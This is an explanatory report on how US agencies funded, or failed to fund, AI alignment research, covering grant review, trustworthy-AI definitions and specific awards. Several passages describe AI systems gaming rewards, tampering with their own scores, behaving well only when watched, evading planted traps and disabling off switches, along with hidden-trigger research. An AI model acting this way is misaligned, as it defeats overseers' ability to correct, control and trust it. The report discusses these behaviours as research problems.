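Specification gaming means meeting a numerical target without doing the intended task. It happens in ordinary systems that do not modify themselves, so adding it corrected the main weakness of the 2016 passage. The new text also describes the danger more bluntly. However, the Council had named four things to study, and the Executive Office wrote only that these risks "need additional research". An applicant in 2017 could have quoted the federal plan to support a proposal on value learning. By mid-2023 that applicant would have found less to quote in the plan, although the NSF's own call now offered funding.

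### A plan with no budget and no owner

The members of the task force that wrote the 2016 plan were well placed to carry it out. Lynne Parker, who co-chaired it with Matheny of IARPA, headed the NSF's Information and Intelligent Systems division, the obvious division to issue a call for proposals on alignment. Launchbury of DARPA was also a member. James Kurose, who headed the NSF's computing directorate, co-chaired the committee that oversaw the task force.

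The plan did not require any agency to act. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies". It set objectives for the whole government, which agencies could pursue as their missions, legal powers and budgets allowed. The passage on long-term safety set no funding or deadline and put no agency in charge. An agency could ignore that passage and still comply with the plan by working on the six other strategies or the four other research topics under safety.

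The plan set objectives but left the creation of funding programs for later. The Council recommended that agencies first work out a framework for carrying out the plan, after which "funding programs may need to be established". It also suggested that NITRD, as coordinator, consider setting up a working group on AI, since NITRD had none. By 2019 the government had created a committee of agency heads and two groups below it to coordinate AI research. But the covering letter to the 2019 plan repeated that the plan set no agendas for individual agencies.

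Congress or an agency head could have filled this gap in the plan by setting aside money for long-term AI safety research. Otherwise, division directors and program officers decided whether to fund it, and they had many other subjects to choose from.

### What the NSF funded instead

In 2019, NSF and Amazon started a program called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, and each promised it up to $10 million over three years. The National Science and Technology Council listed the program's topics as including transparency, explainability, accountability, and harmful bias and ways to reduce it. These closely match the 2016 plan's section on fairness, but the list includes none of the plan's long-term safety items.

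The NSF and its partners announced seven National AI Research Institutes in 2020 and eleven more in 2021, at about $20 million each over five years, or $360 million in all. They worked on subjects such as machine-learning theory, agriculture, education and chemistry. One institute in the first round had "trustworthy AI" in its name, and it applied the idea to weather, climate and coastal oceans. None of the eighteen had long-term safety as its stated subject, although some of their researchers may have done relevant work.

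The plan's non-binding status may not fully explain why there was no call for proposals on long-term safety. Fairness had no budget line or responsible agency in the plan either, yet the NSF issued a call for it. The harms of unfair AI systems were already well documented. In the companion report of 2016, the National Science and Technology Council discussed evidence of racial bias in risk scores that judges used, and a photo-captioning system that had labeled dark-skinned faces as gorillas. By 2019 fairness also had specialist conferences, so the NSF could expect plenty of applicants and qualified reviewers. Long-term safety had a few research groups and no comparable public failures yet.

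A company was also willing to pay half the cost of the call on fairness. When the NSF finally issued a call on AI safety in 2023, private donors again shared the cost. Outside money may have given program officers a reason to choose one subject from a plan that did not rank them, though two calls are too few to establish a pattern.

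## How "trustworthy" and "robust" AI programs differ from alignment research

Fairness was one of several qualities that governments grouped under trustworthy AI. The US list, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has seven characteristics. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. An expert group had drawn up seven requirements for the EU four years earlier, which appear in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The two lists largely match:

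| NIST characteristic | Meaning | Nearest EU requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and reliable | Meets the requirements of its intended use, and keeps meeting them | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Technical robustness and safety |
| Secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and unexpected events | Technical robustness and safety |
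| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and seek redress | Accountability; transparency |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how and why it reached a decision | Transparency |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protects personal information | Privacy and data governance |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does not discriminate | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
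| (none) | People can make informed decisions and supervise the system | Human agency and oversight |
| (none) | Benefits everyone, including future generations | Societal and environmental well-being |

Both lists are for organizations that build or use AI, and neither is a research agenda. But people discussing research also adopted the lists' terms. For example, the Federation of American Scientists relied mainly on NIST's definition when it chose its four categories of trustworthy-AI grants.

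NIST's definitions mostly take a system's purpose as given. A system is valid if evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of "a specific intended use", and safe if it endangers nobody "under defined conditions". As with the safety methods from aviation, somebody has to state the use and conditions correctly, and alignment research studies cases in which they don't or can't. NIST also recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function, and human oversight comes first on the European list. Both items are close to alignment, and an alignment project could fit under either if reviewers interpreted it broadly.

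### Two agendas that used both vocabularies

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, made the difference precise. When engineers prove that a system behaves correctly, they prove a statement of this form:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ.

Even if the proof is sound, the system can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, as when a self-driving car meets weather that its designers had ruled out. The requirement ψ may also be wrong. Suppose designers require a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can meet this requirement by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designers should have required a clean floor. A proof can't catch this mistake, because it only checks the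 robot's behavior against ψ.

Robustness research mostly deals with false assumptions about a system's environment (φ), and alignment research mostly with wrong requirements for its behavior (ψ). Russell and colleagues called for both kinds of research. They divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control, each with a version for near-term systems and another for much more capable ones. Near-term control research, for example, includes the handover between an automated car and its driver, while the long-term version includes corrigibility, meaning that a system does not try to stop people from switching it off or changing its purpose. A funder could support only the near-term work under all four headings and still describe its program in the agenda's terms.

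The word "robust" had an especially wide range of meanings. Russell and colleagues used it for systems that reliably do what people want, which includes alignment. The NSF's Robust Intelligence program covers research on systems that can sense, learn, reason and communicate, which is most of AI. A grant with "robust" in its program name might therefore have nothing to do with safety.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the cleaning robot to explain the five problems that the National Science and Technology Council later quoted. In two of them, harmful side effects and reward hacking, the objective is wrong. In scalable oversight, the objective is right but takes too much effort to check often. In the other two, the objective is right but the robot learns badly: it tries something dangerous while exploring, or it fails in unfamiliar conditions. The paper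 argued that researchers could study these problems productively without bringing up superintelligence.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reported a sizable literature on exploration and unfamiliar conditions, but less on wrong objectives. It listed privacy, fairness, security and transparency separately as related problems, and all four are on NIST's list. Most of the official vocabulary thus covered subjects that the paper treated as peripheral.

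### Six alignment problems in program terms

| Alignment problem | Nearest program term | What a project under that term would do | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspecified goals | Validity; learning from demonstration | Check a system against its requirements, or infer a task from examples | Finding out that the requirements themselves are wrong |
| Reward tampering | Security | Keep outsiders from corrupting data or code | A system that has legitimate access and gains by altering its own score |
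| Oversight of systems that outperform their overseers | Human oversight; explainability | Let a person review decisions and the reasons for them | Work that the person could not judge even with the reasons |
| Deceptive behavior | Transparency; interpretability | Trace what led to a particular output | A system that behaves well only when someone is likely to check |
| Resistance to correction | Human control; ability to shut down | Build a reliable off switch or handover procedure | The system's incentive to interfere with the switch |
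| Unusual inputs | Robustness | Train and test on shifted, noisy or hostile data | A system that stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal |

The program terms cover most of the problem in the last row but much less of the problems in the others. *Goal Alignment*, an NSF-supported paper, traces many wrong objectives to users who misjudge how the system will behave when given them, so a better language for writing objectives would not be enough to prevent misspecified goals.

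Amodei and colleagues suggested reducing the need for oversight by training a system that sees its true reward in only a small fraction of cases. It would have to learn substitutes that are easier to check, such as whether the room looks clean, and when to trust them. This saves the overseer's time, but someone must still be able to give a correct rating occasionally. To catch reward hacking, they suggested planting weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone, and stopping the system if it exploited one. But they warned that a capable enough system might recognize the trap and do something less obvious, at which point reward hacking also becomes a problem of deception.

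Engineers can test whether an off switch works without learning whether the system has an incentive to disable it. Giving the system a reason to leave the switch alone goes beyond ordinary engineering. The Future of Life Institute describes a model by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley in which a robot can either announce its plan, so that a person can switch it off, or bypass the person and go ahead. A robot with a fixed objective goes ahead and disables the switch. If the robot is instead unsure what the person wants, and its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to them, going ahead has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 5 if the person stops the plan only when it is bad, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

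### One project in either vocabulary

In 2019 the NSF began a $175,000 grant to Stanford University for research on robots that learn people's preferences. People often can't give a robot's action a reliable score, and they struggle to demonstrate a task on an arm with many joints. The project would ask them to compare or rank behaviors instead. In a standard model of such comparisons, the probability that someone prefers behavior A to behavior B is

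P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the person's unknown reward function. If A is worth one unit more than B, the person picks A about 73 percent of the time. After enough answers, the algorithm can estimate R. A cautious driver and a hurried one have different reward functions, though, and a single estimate fitted to both may suit neither. The Stanford project would therefore learn a mixture of several reward functions.

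The abstract is about assistive arms, self-driving cars and the cost of labeled data. The same project could be summarized in two ways:

- **Robotics:** Training data for robots is expensive, and human demonstrations are poor. This project will learn users' preferences from rankings, so that people and robots can work together safely and efficiently.
- **Alignment:** People can't reliably score what an AI system does, so a system trained on their scores may learn the wrong objective. This project will infer objectives from comparisons and allow for people who want different things.

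The algorithms would be identical, and a funder did pay for something close to the second version. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023) describes a $250,000 grant to Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford for closely related work, again on learning mixtures of reward functions from comparisons. Both abstracts promise "safe and seamless" interaction. The private grant came from a 2018 program on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Conn's announcement, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018), Sadigh hoped the work would help build algorithms for "AGIs" that interact safely with people.

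The two projects differed slightly. Sadigh's NSF project also included planning how a person and a robot arm share control. Her private grant included a study of how well the models hold up when people act in ways that the learned rewards can't explain, which the NSF abstract doesn't mention. One pair of grants is weak evidence, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if applicants adapt their proposals to the funder.

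At Berkeley, the grant abstract differed more from the research. The NSF gave the university $1,374,893 for 2017 to 2021 for robots that learn from people in warehouses and homes, with "surface decluttering" as the test. *Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning (SCHooL)*, a set of slides by the investigators Goldberg, Abbeel and colleagues, describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a central part of the framework. In this game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows at first what earns it. Russell was one of the four investigators. In a separate $342,727 private grant from the Future of Life Institute, he warned that better decision-making in pursuit of a misaligned objective could leave humanity worse off.

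NSF records list two papers under the Berkeley award that are plainly about alignment. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* names the value-alignment problem in its first sentence. *Should Robots be Obedient?* proves that when people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that obeys literally. It also examines what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the person. The obedience paper appeared at a conference in August 2017, just before the grant officially began, so the grant can't have paid for most of that work. But the investigators evidently considered it part of the project.

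They also had a reason to write about warehouses, because the money came from a robotics program. In a later edition of the program's call, *National Robotics Initiative 2.0*, NSF asked for "scalability" and "collaborative robots", and the Berkeley title begins with similar words, "Scalable Collaborative".

### Did the framing protect alignment work or divert it?

These grants suggest that the official vocabulary let researchers study alignment without winning an argument about superintelligence. A reviewer who thought such systems were centuries away could still approve a robot that learns what its user wants. Explicit language drew criticism. Russell and colleagues reported that people had called their agenda and its motives "anti-AI", a description they disputed.

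The EU's expert group included a short passage on longer-term concerns in its draft guidelines of December 2018, which the European Commission put out for consultation. In a footnote, the group warned that self-improving general AI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had been careful. It proposed investing in research to reduce the uncertainty about long-term risks. But it called the passage "highly controversial" among its members, who could not agree on how serious the concerns were. None of the seven requirements in the final guidelines is about this danger.

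The case against the framing is that it also affected which projects people thought of proposing. One robustness experiment Amodei and colleagues suggested was to train a speech recognizer on a standard dataset, test it on noisy and accented speech, and check whether its confidence matched its accuracy. The data already exists, and an applicant can promise a measurable result. For reward hacking, they described existing work as mostly theoretical and suggested building simulated worlds in which a system could distort its own perceptions to collect reward. An applicant would have to build the world first, then convince a panel that cheating in it mattered. Under a call for robust or reliable systems, the speech project is the safer proposal. Even the Berkeley team promised to measure how well robots cleared surfaces rather than whether they accepted correction.

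Amodei and colleagues wanted alignment experiments for the same reason that funders like benchmarks, so measurement itself was not the obstacle. A call for proposals could have asked for experiments in simulated worlds. How well these programs served alignment research seems to depend on the problem. Value learning did well under robotics because makers of household robots need it anyway. No product makers had a similar need for research on deception or on overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Few systems of the time had these faults to measure, so programs framed around the faults of existing products gave researchers little reason to propose work on them.

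### Telling a new label from a new subject

Some newer grant titles use the word "alignment". Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, held a $470,000 Robust Intelligence grant from 2016 to 2019 for "High Confidence, Efficient Learning Under Rich Task Specifications". NSF later awarded him $599,969 from the same program for *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. Another recent NSF award, *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment*, is about users who want different things, much like the Stanford robotics project.

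A new project title is weak evidence of new research. Niekum's newer project does address alignment, because it examines what people's choices between two outputs mean. If developers get that wrong, a system trained on those choices learns the wrong objective. But a roboticist could have studied the same question in 2016 without mentioning alignment.

A better test would be to remove the fashionable words from old and new abstracts by the same researchers, hide the dates, and ask readers which failure each project could detect. If the answers were the same before and after, only the label changed. The experiments in the resulting papers would be stronger evidence, since applicants write abstracts to fit a call. A preference-learning project that used to count how many questions a robot needs to ask, and now measures whether a system exploits errors in the learned reward, has changed its subject.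 Rejected proposals would also show whether researchers proposed alignment projects under that name and were turned down, but the NSF keeps those proposals confidential.

Until someone does this work, counts based on titles and keywords are likely to miss alignment research from before 2023 and to count some later research as new when only its name has changed. Both errors make the growth in public funding look larger than it was.

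## How proposals are prepared, reviewed and timed

Before 2023, researchers who wanted NSF money for alignment had to compete in general programs. For example, under the rules in 2022, a computer scientist at a US university who wanted to study how AI systems exploit errors in a reward learned from people's preferences would have had to apply to one of these programs.

### From idea to award

The scientist first chooses a program. The main route in 2022 was NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs*, which offered about $280 million for 400 to 600 awards across ten programs. The broad Robust Intelligence program was the obvious choice. NSF also welcomed proposals that spanned several programs, so the project would not have been hard to place.

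Many alignment researchers could not have led a proposal. A principal investigator needed a tenured or tenure-track post, or a full-time paid research or teaching job, at a US university or nonprofit research organization. That ruled out staff at AI companies, researchers at Oxford and people living on personal grants. MIRI, a US nonprofit with salaried researchers, could probably have applied. Since 2020 NSF had also limited each researcher to two core proposals in any 12 months, so a speculative project used a slot that could have gone to one more likely to be funded.

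A small project could cost up to $600,000 over three years, compared with $500,000 in NSF's 2018 call, *Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS): Core Programs*. Applicants had to explain how they would evaluate their results. NSF's examples included controlled experiments and peer review of theories and proofs, so a theoretical project did not need a benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods).

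Under NSF's *Chapter III*, a program officer reads the proposal and usually asks three to ten outside experts to review it. The applicant may suggest reviewers or ask NSF to avoid certain people, but the officer decides. Reviewers judge the proposal on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. On both criteria, they consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to assess success, how qualified the team is, and whether it has the resources it needs.

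In computer science, the reviewers nearly always meet as a panel. *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (Rissi, 2023) reports that panels alone reviewed 91 percent of CISE proposals in fiscal 2021, and that each of these proposals received about four written reviews. Officers combined a panel with separate specialist reviewers for only 6 percent of CISE proposals, compared with 51 percent in biology and 68 percent in the social sciences. An officer could put an alignment specialist on the panel, but a panel judges a whole batch of proposals, and a single alignment proposal would be a weak reason to give a specialist a seat.

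Each reviewer rates the proposal from poor (1) to excellent (5). Funded proposals across the NSF averaged 4.1 in fiscal 2021, and the agency declined nearly 1,500 others rated at least that high. Suppose three reviewers give the reward project 5, 5 and 4, and the fourth finds the whole concern far-fetched and gives it a 2. The average is 4.0, slightly below that of funded proposals. A 4 from the last reviewer would have raised it to 4.5, so one skeptic can greatly lower a proposal's rating.

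The program officer then recommends whether to fund the proposal, considering the mix of ideas, career stages and regions among the program's awards. An alignment proposal that had scored well could therefore benefit if the officer wanted variety. After that, the award needs only approval from the division director and the grants office.

Outside reviewers have since lost some of their influence. In December 2025, NSF lowered its minimum from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, only one of whom must come from outside in some cases, according to McKenzie (2026) in *FYI science policy briefs*. In a memo to staff, NSF cited a smaller workforce and a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown.

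### Success rates and waiting times

About one in four computing proposals succeeded, and the rate hardly changed over the period. The table uses Rissi's figures:

| Fiscal year | CISE proposals | CISE awards | Success rate | Median CISE research award, per year | Decided within six months (whole NSF) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 9,150 | 2,098 | 23% | $166,000 | 72% |
| 2019 | 8,616 | 2,009 | 23% | $167,000 | 61% |
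| 2020 | 7,932 | 1,971 | 25% | $166,000 | 68% |
| 2021 | 7,247 | 1,739 | 24% | $167,000 | 65% |

NSF research grants lasted about three years on average, so a typical computing award was worth around $500,000 in total.

Across the NSF in fiscal 2021, researchers who had never led or co-led an NSF project had a success rate of 20 percent, compared with 30 percent for those who had. Career stage seems to have mattered little, since the rate was 24 percent for researchers within ten years of their last degree and 26 percent for those further along. AI was somewhat more open to newcomers than other fields. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that repeat recipients made up 61 percent of those who received federal AI grants, compared with 70 percent across all subjects.

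The official timeline, NSF's *Exhibit III-1*, allows 90 days for preparing a proposal, six months for review and 30 days for processing the award, or about ten months in all. Roughly a third of proposals took longer than six months to review. Until 2020, computing researchers also had to wait to submit proposals because, as NSF's *Funding Information* explains, the core programs accepted them only during an annual window. Someone who had an idea just after the window closed might wait a year to submit it and more than a year and a half in total for the money. From October 2020, NSF accepted small proposals at any time.

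The ten-month wait mattered more for experiments on specific models than for theoretical alignment work, such as a proof about reward learning, which would not go out of date in that time. A team that began planning experiments on OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in spring 2019 would have received its money in early 2020 at the earliest, shortly before GPT-3 appeared, and would have finished around the time of GPT-4. The team could have switched to newer models if it had access to them, but the panel would have judged a plan based on GPT-2.

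### What an award costs the applicant

The usual estimate of how long a proposal takes comes from von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*. In late 2012 they surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about their most recent application to NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or the NSF. The lead investigator had spent 116 hours on average, and the other investigators 55 hours between them. Most applications fail, so the cost of winning one award is higher:

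hours per award = (116 + 55) / success rate

At a success rate of 20 percent, this gives 171 / 0.2 = 855 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The result varies a great deal with the applicant's chances:

| Applicant | Success rate | Hours per award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey respondent with a grant in the previous three years | 49% (17 of 35) | 352 |
| Experienced NSF investigator, 2021 | 30% | 570 |
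| Average CISE applicant, 2021 | 24% | 713 |
| New NSF investigator, 2021 | 20% | 855 |
| Survey respondent without a recent grant | 7% (1 of 15) | 2,565 |

The last row is weak evidence. With one success in 15, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 30 percent. NSF's own figures show a much smaller gap between newcomers and others.

The hours may also be wrong for computer science, since the survey included no computer scientists and psychologists spent longer on each proposal than astronomers did. Time spent was unrelated to success, which suggests that some applicants could have spent less.

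The formula also treats every rejected proposal as worthless, but applicants can revise and resubmit one, presumably in less time than it took to write. Respondents gave the other benefits of writing proposals an average rating of 4.9 on a seven-point scale, with sharper scientific thinking rated highest. Social Science Space's *Simply Applying for a Competitive Grant Is a Win* (2018) reports that scientists sometimes gained more from the writing than from the money, because it led to new lines of research and working relationships with colleagues.

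For a professor with students to support, $500,000 is well worth about 713 hours of work, since it comes to $700 of research money per hour. Researchers who could get private money had less reason to apply for a government grant. Private donors to AI safety sometimes accept a two-page application and answer within a few months. Others ask for a short outline and invite full proposals only from the best applicants, as the Future of Life Institute did in its 2015 competition.

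Asking for outlines first can save applicants a lot of work. Suppose an outline takes 10 hours, the funder invites 40 percent of applicants to write a full proposal, which takes the usual 171 hours, and half of those win. The overall success rate is still 20 percent, but the average applicant spends 10 + 0.4 × 171 = 78 hours, and applicants' total work per award falls from 855 hours to 392. NSF asked for neither outlines nor preliminary proposals in its 2022 core call.

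### Evidence that panels penalize unusual work

Reviewers might mark alignment proposals down simply for being unfamiliar. Direct evidence is lacking, but researchers have studied how reviewers treat unusual proposals in other fields. Many funders, including the European Research Council, use review panels, so studies from outside the NSF are relevant.

The best experiment is by Boudreau and colleagues, who ran a real grant competition in medical research and published the results in 2016. They had 142 researchers each score 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. They measured novelty by counting the pairs of a proposal's medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and so did proposals close to the evaluator's own specialty. Because proposals were assigned randomly, harsher reviewers don't explain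 the novel proposals' lower scores, but some of those proposals may have been weaker.

Also in 2016, Bromham and colleagues analyzed every proposal to a large Australian Research Council program over five years, 18,476 in all, including those that were rejected. Outsiders can't get such data from the NSF. The study scored each proposal by how far apart its fields of research were in a standard classification. The more interdisciplinary the proposal, the lower its chance of funding, even after allowing for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. The researchers could not rule out that interdisciplinary proposals did worse because they are harder to write well. The program covered computing and most other subjects outside medicine, so the result applies more directly to computer science than Boudreau's does. Alignment proposals that drew on philosophy or economics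 as well as machine learning would have been at risk of the same disadvantage.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. In a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers scored 25 cancer-research applications in panels modeled on those of the NIH. Two ratings of the same application were, on average, no more alike than ratings of two different ones. That probably exaggerates the problem, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, and reviewers find it harder to agree on how to rank proposals that are all good.

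A less extreme figure comes from an earlier large study that von Hippel and von Hippel cite, which put the reliability of a single review at 0.15 to 0.2, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging several reviews helps. For k independent reviews with reliability r, the standard formula is

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the four reviews usual in CISE, 41% to 50% of the variation in average scores would come from the proposals themselves, and the rest from which reviewers read them.

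Disagreement of this kind very likely occurs in computer science too. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43. The conference accepted less than a quarter of submissions, so more than half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. These were finished papers, and proposals for work not yet done should be harder to judge.

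The penalty for novelty is less certain to carry over to computer science. Reviewers have reason to be cautious about medical studies because a failed one can waste years of laboratory work, while many computing experiments are easy to repeat or abandon. Computer scientists may therefore be more tolerant of odd ideas. But NSF has conceded the general point in at least one field, writing in its call for *High-Risk Research in Anthropology (HRRA)* that proposals with a high risk of failure and large potential payoffs "are less able to compete with standard research proposals".

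But random disagreement among reviewers can't explain why so few grants went to alignment. If luck decides many awards, some alignment proposals should have been funded by chance. A consistent bias among reviewers or a lack of applications better explains a persistent shortage.

### How an alignment proposal would have looked to a panel

Alignment proposals before 2023 would probably have scored lower partly because the field had few senior academics who could review them. In 2026, an NSF official described difficulty recruiting reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies, according to the *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. NSF planned to start addressing this by revising its conflict-of-interest rules. In a field with a few dozen full-time researchers, many of the qualified reviewers will have worked with the applicant.

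More alignment specialists on the panels might not have raised the scores. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own work, so an alignment researcher might have judged an alignment proposal more harshly than a roboticist would. But a specialist could have explained to the other panelists why the problem was worth studying.

Reviewers also had to consider whether the plan included a way to assess success, and alignment researchers had few ready-made tests and little earlier data. NSF did not require benchmarks or preliminary results, and in the 2022 core call only two programs, on computer systems and networks, had reviewers consider how well applicants would quantify their results. But applicants without benchmarks or preliminary results had less to show a doubtful reviewer.

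Publication habits may have hurt some applicants. Much alignment work appeared on the Alignment Forum or as preprints rather than in journals. A lack of journal articles would not have hurt a researcher with papers at NeurIPS, because computer scientists publish their main results at conferences and don't put much weight on journals. But someone whose best work was a series of forum posts would have had trouble convincing a panel that they were qualified.

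The case for alignment research also rests heavily on its benefit to society, which NSF judges under its broader impacts criterion. In a survey by the National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's review policy, 61 percent of NSF staff said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34 percent weighed the two equally, and 5 percent favored broader impacts. Of the same staff, 96 percent thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but 53 percent thought so of broader impacts. An applicant who argued mainly from the danger of future AI systems was therefore relying on the criterion that staff generally gave less weight and found harder to judge. The survey covered staff rather than panelists and came after the period in question, though the criteria were the same.

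Alignment research could still be funded. Panels do approve work in new fields, as they did with fairness in AI, and they approved the Stanford and Berkeley projects on robots that learn from people. But both teams could point to a practical use, and the Berkeley investigators were already well known. Their success is weak evidence of how a panel would have treated a newcomer's proposal on AI systems that deceive their overseers.

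### Grants without a panel

NSF has long had a way to fund proposals that cautious reviewers might reject. In 1989, after complaints that reviewers were too conservative, it introduced Small Grants for Exploratory Research, according to Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research (EAGER) replaced them in 2009, according to Robohub's *Funding High Risk Proposals at the National Science Foundation*. An EAGER grant pays up to $300,000 over two years for an untested idea that might transform a field. NSF staff review the proposal, normally without consulting outside experts.

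Between fiscal 2018 and 2021, CISE funded 404 of 495 EAGER proposals, or 82 percent. The rate is high partly because applicants must discuss their idea with a program officer before submitting, and officers discourage ideas they don't want. EAGER grants made up about 5 percent of CISE's awards, and their number fell from 136 in 2018 to 59 in 2021.

One $300,000 EAGER grant could have made a difference to alignment, since it would have equaled nearly 5 percent of all spending on explicit safety work in 2016. It could have paid for the preliminary results and test environments that a full proposal lacked. EAGER grants also weaken the argument that panels kept alignment out, because a single interested program officer could have backed a project without a panel.

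EAGER grants could not have supported a field for long, though. Under the program's early rules, NSF required full external review for any renewal, so researchers who wanted funding beyond two years had to go through a panel anyway. Applicants also had to find a program officer willing to take the risk, which was easier for professors who already knew NSF staff.

### Why nobody can measure the bias directly

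A researcher would need both declined and funded proposals to test whether panels were biased against alignment research. NSF releases copies of funded proposals on request but keeps declined ones confidential, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether panels rejected many alignment proposals or never saw any.

Alignment researchers could partly get around this by pooling the reviews of their own rejected proposals, which NSF sends to applicants in full with the reviewers' names removed. But people with a grievance would be more likely to contribute, and the collection would lack rejected proposals from other fields for comparison.

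An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could write up one project in two versions, one in the language of robotics and one in the language of alignment, and assign them at random to mock panels like those that Pier and colleagues used. Reviewers vary so much that each version would need many panels. The experiment would also measure the attitudes of today's reviewers, who have seen far more capable AI systems than panelists had in 2018.

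## How DARPA and IARPA chose their AI assurance programs

At DARPA and IARPA, a program manager chooses the research problem before any outside team applies. Skeptical reviewers therefore had less power to block alignment research than at the NSF, but a researcher with a good idea needed a manager who wanted it. Between 2017 and 2020 the two agencies started four large programs on AI assurance (evidence that a system meets its safety requirements), but none of them was about alignment.

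### From a manager's idea to a contract

Windham's *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* describes DARPA's decisions as mostly "bottom-up". The director and deputy director name broad technical areas, and managers propose programs after consulting researchers. A new manager doesn't have to know the agency well. In *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, Ranka recalls arriving in 2008 with little management experience or knowledge of DARPA.

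The manager has to answer the eight questions in DARPA's Heilmeier Catechism, named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. They cover the program's aim, current practice, what is new, who would benefit, the risks, the cost, the duration, and the "exams" that would show success. If the directors approve the program, the manager issues a call with phases and numerical targets, and DARPA signs contracts with teams.

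Outside experts have a smaller role at DARPA and IARPA than at the NSF. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) states that the agency would convene expert panels "if necessary" and would not rate proposals against one another. Technical merit was the most important criterion, followed by relevance to DARPA's mission and realistic costs. Applicants to TrojAI, IARPA's program on hidden triggers, first sent a concept paper with three pages of technical content, according to the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019). A government panel ranked the papers and invited the best applicants to write full proposals. The whole process was to take four months.

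TrojAI was open to companies, nonprofits and foreign universities, so researchers at Oxford or at an AI company could have applied to it, though the NSF's rules kept them from applying for NSF funding. However, they would have had to work on hidden triggers.

| Program | Dates | Systems studied | Planned scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable AI (DARPA) | 2017–2021 | Classifiers of images and other data; simulated drones | 8–12 teams at $0.8–2 million each per year |
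| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | 2018–2022, as planned | Vehicles with learned components | Several teams in each of four areas |
| GARD (DARPA) | Four years from December 2019, as planned | Systems that recognize images, sound or video | Several teams, with no amount fixed in advance |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | 2020 to about 2024 | Image classifiers, later also language models | 8–10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time, and 16–20 students or postdocs |

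The plan for Explainable AI implies spending of about $6 million to $24 million a year. Even the low end is close to what the whole field of explicit AI safety work spent in 2016. TrojAI was much smaller, with the equivalent of about two full-time senior researchers in its original plan.

### Explaining a system to its user

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI program in 2015, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). That was a year before the federal plan named long-term safety. The program was for people who depend on an AI system's decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for applicants, describes two such people. An analyst uses a system to search a large collection of images and video, then decides which of its finds to pursue. An operator reviews what a simulated drone did on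 a mission, then decides which tasks to give it next.

Teams could train neural networks to learn features that people can understand, use models that are easier to interpret, or build a simple approximation of an opaque system. DARPA planned to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed their own task better, and trusted the system appropriately. Helping users correct the system's errors counted as "extra credit".

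None of these measures directly checks that an explanation matches the computation behind a decision. They were a reasonable choice for an analyst who needs to spot false alarms, but they leave a serious gap for alignment, because a system that concealed its aims could give explanations that users found clear and useful.

About 12,700 people took part in user studies for DARPA's XAI program, according to a summary of *DARPA XAI Program Retrospective* (2026). In one study, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, an algorithm looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained each decision with similar examples. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself, according to slides from the National Academies. They had learned how the algorithm behaved, which is useful if they can also tell when it is wrong.

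Another team drew less encouraging lessons in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle, and the team found these agents hard to explain. Explanations also had to be closely tailored to each situation, so a method that worked for one drone mission might be of little use for another, let alone for a far more capable system.

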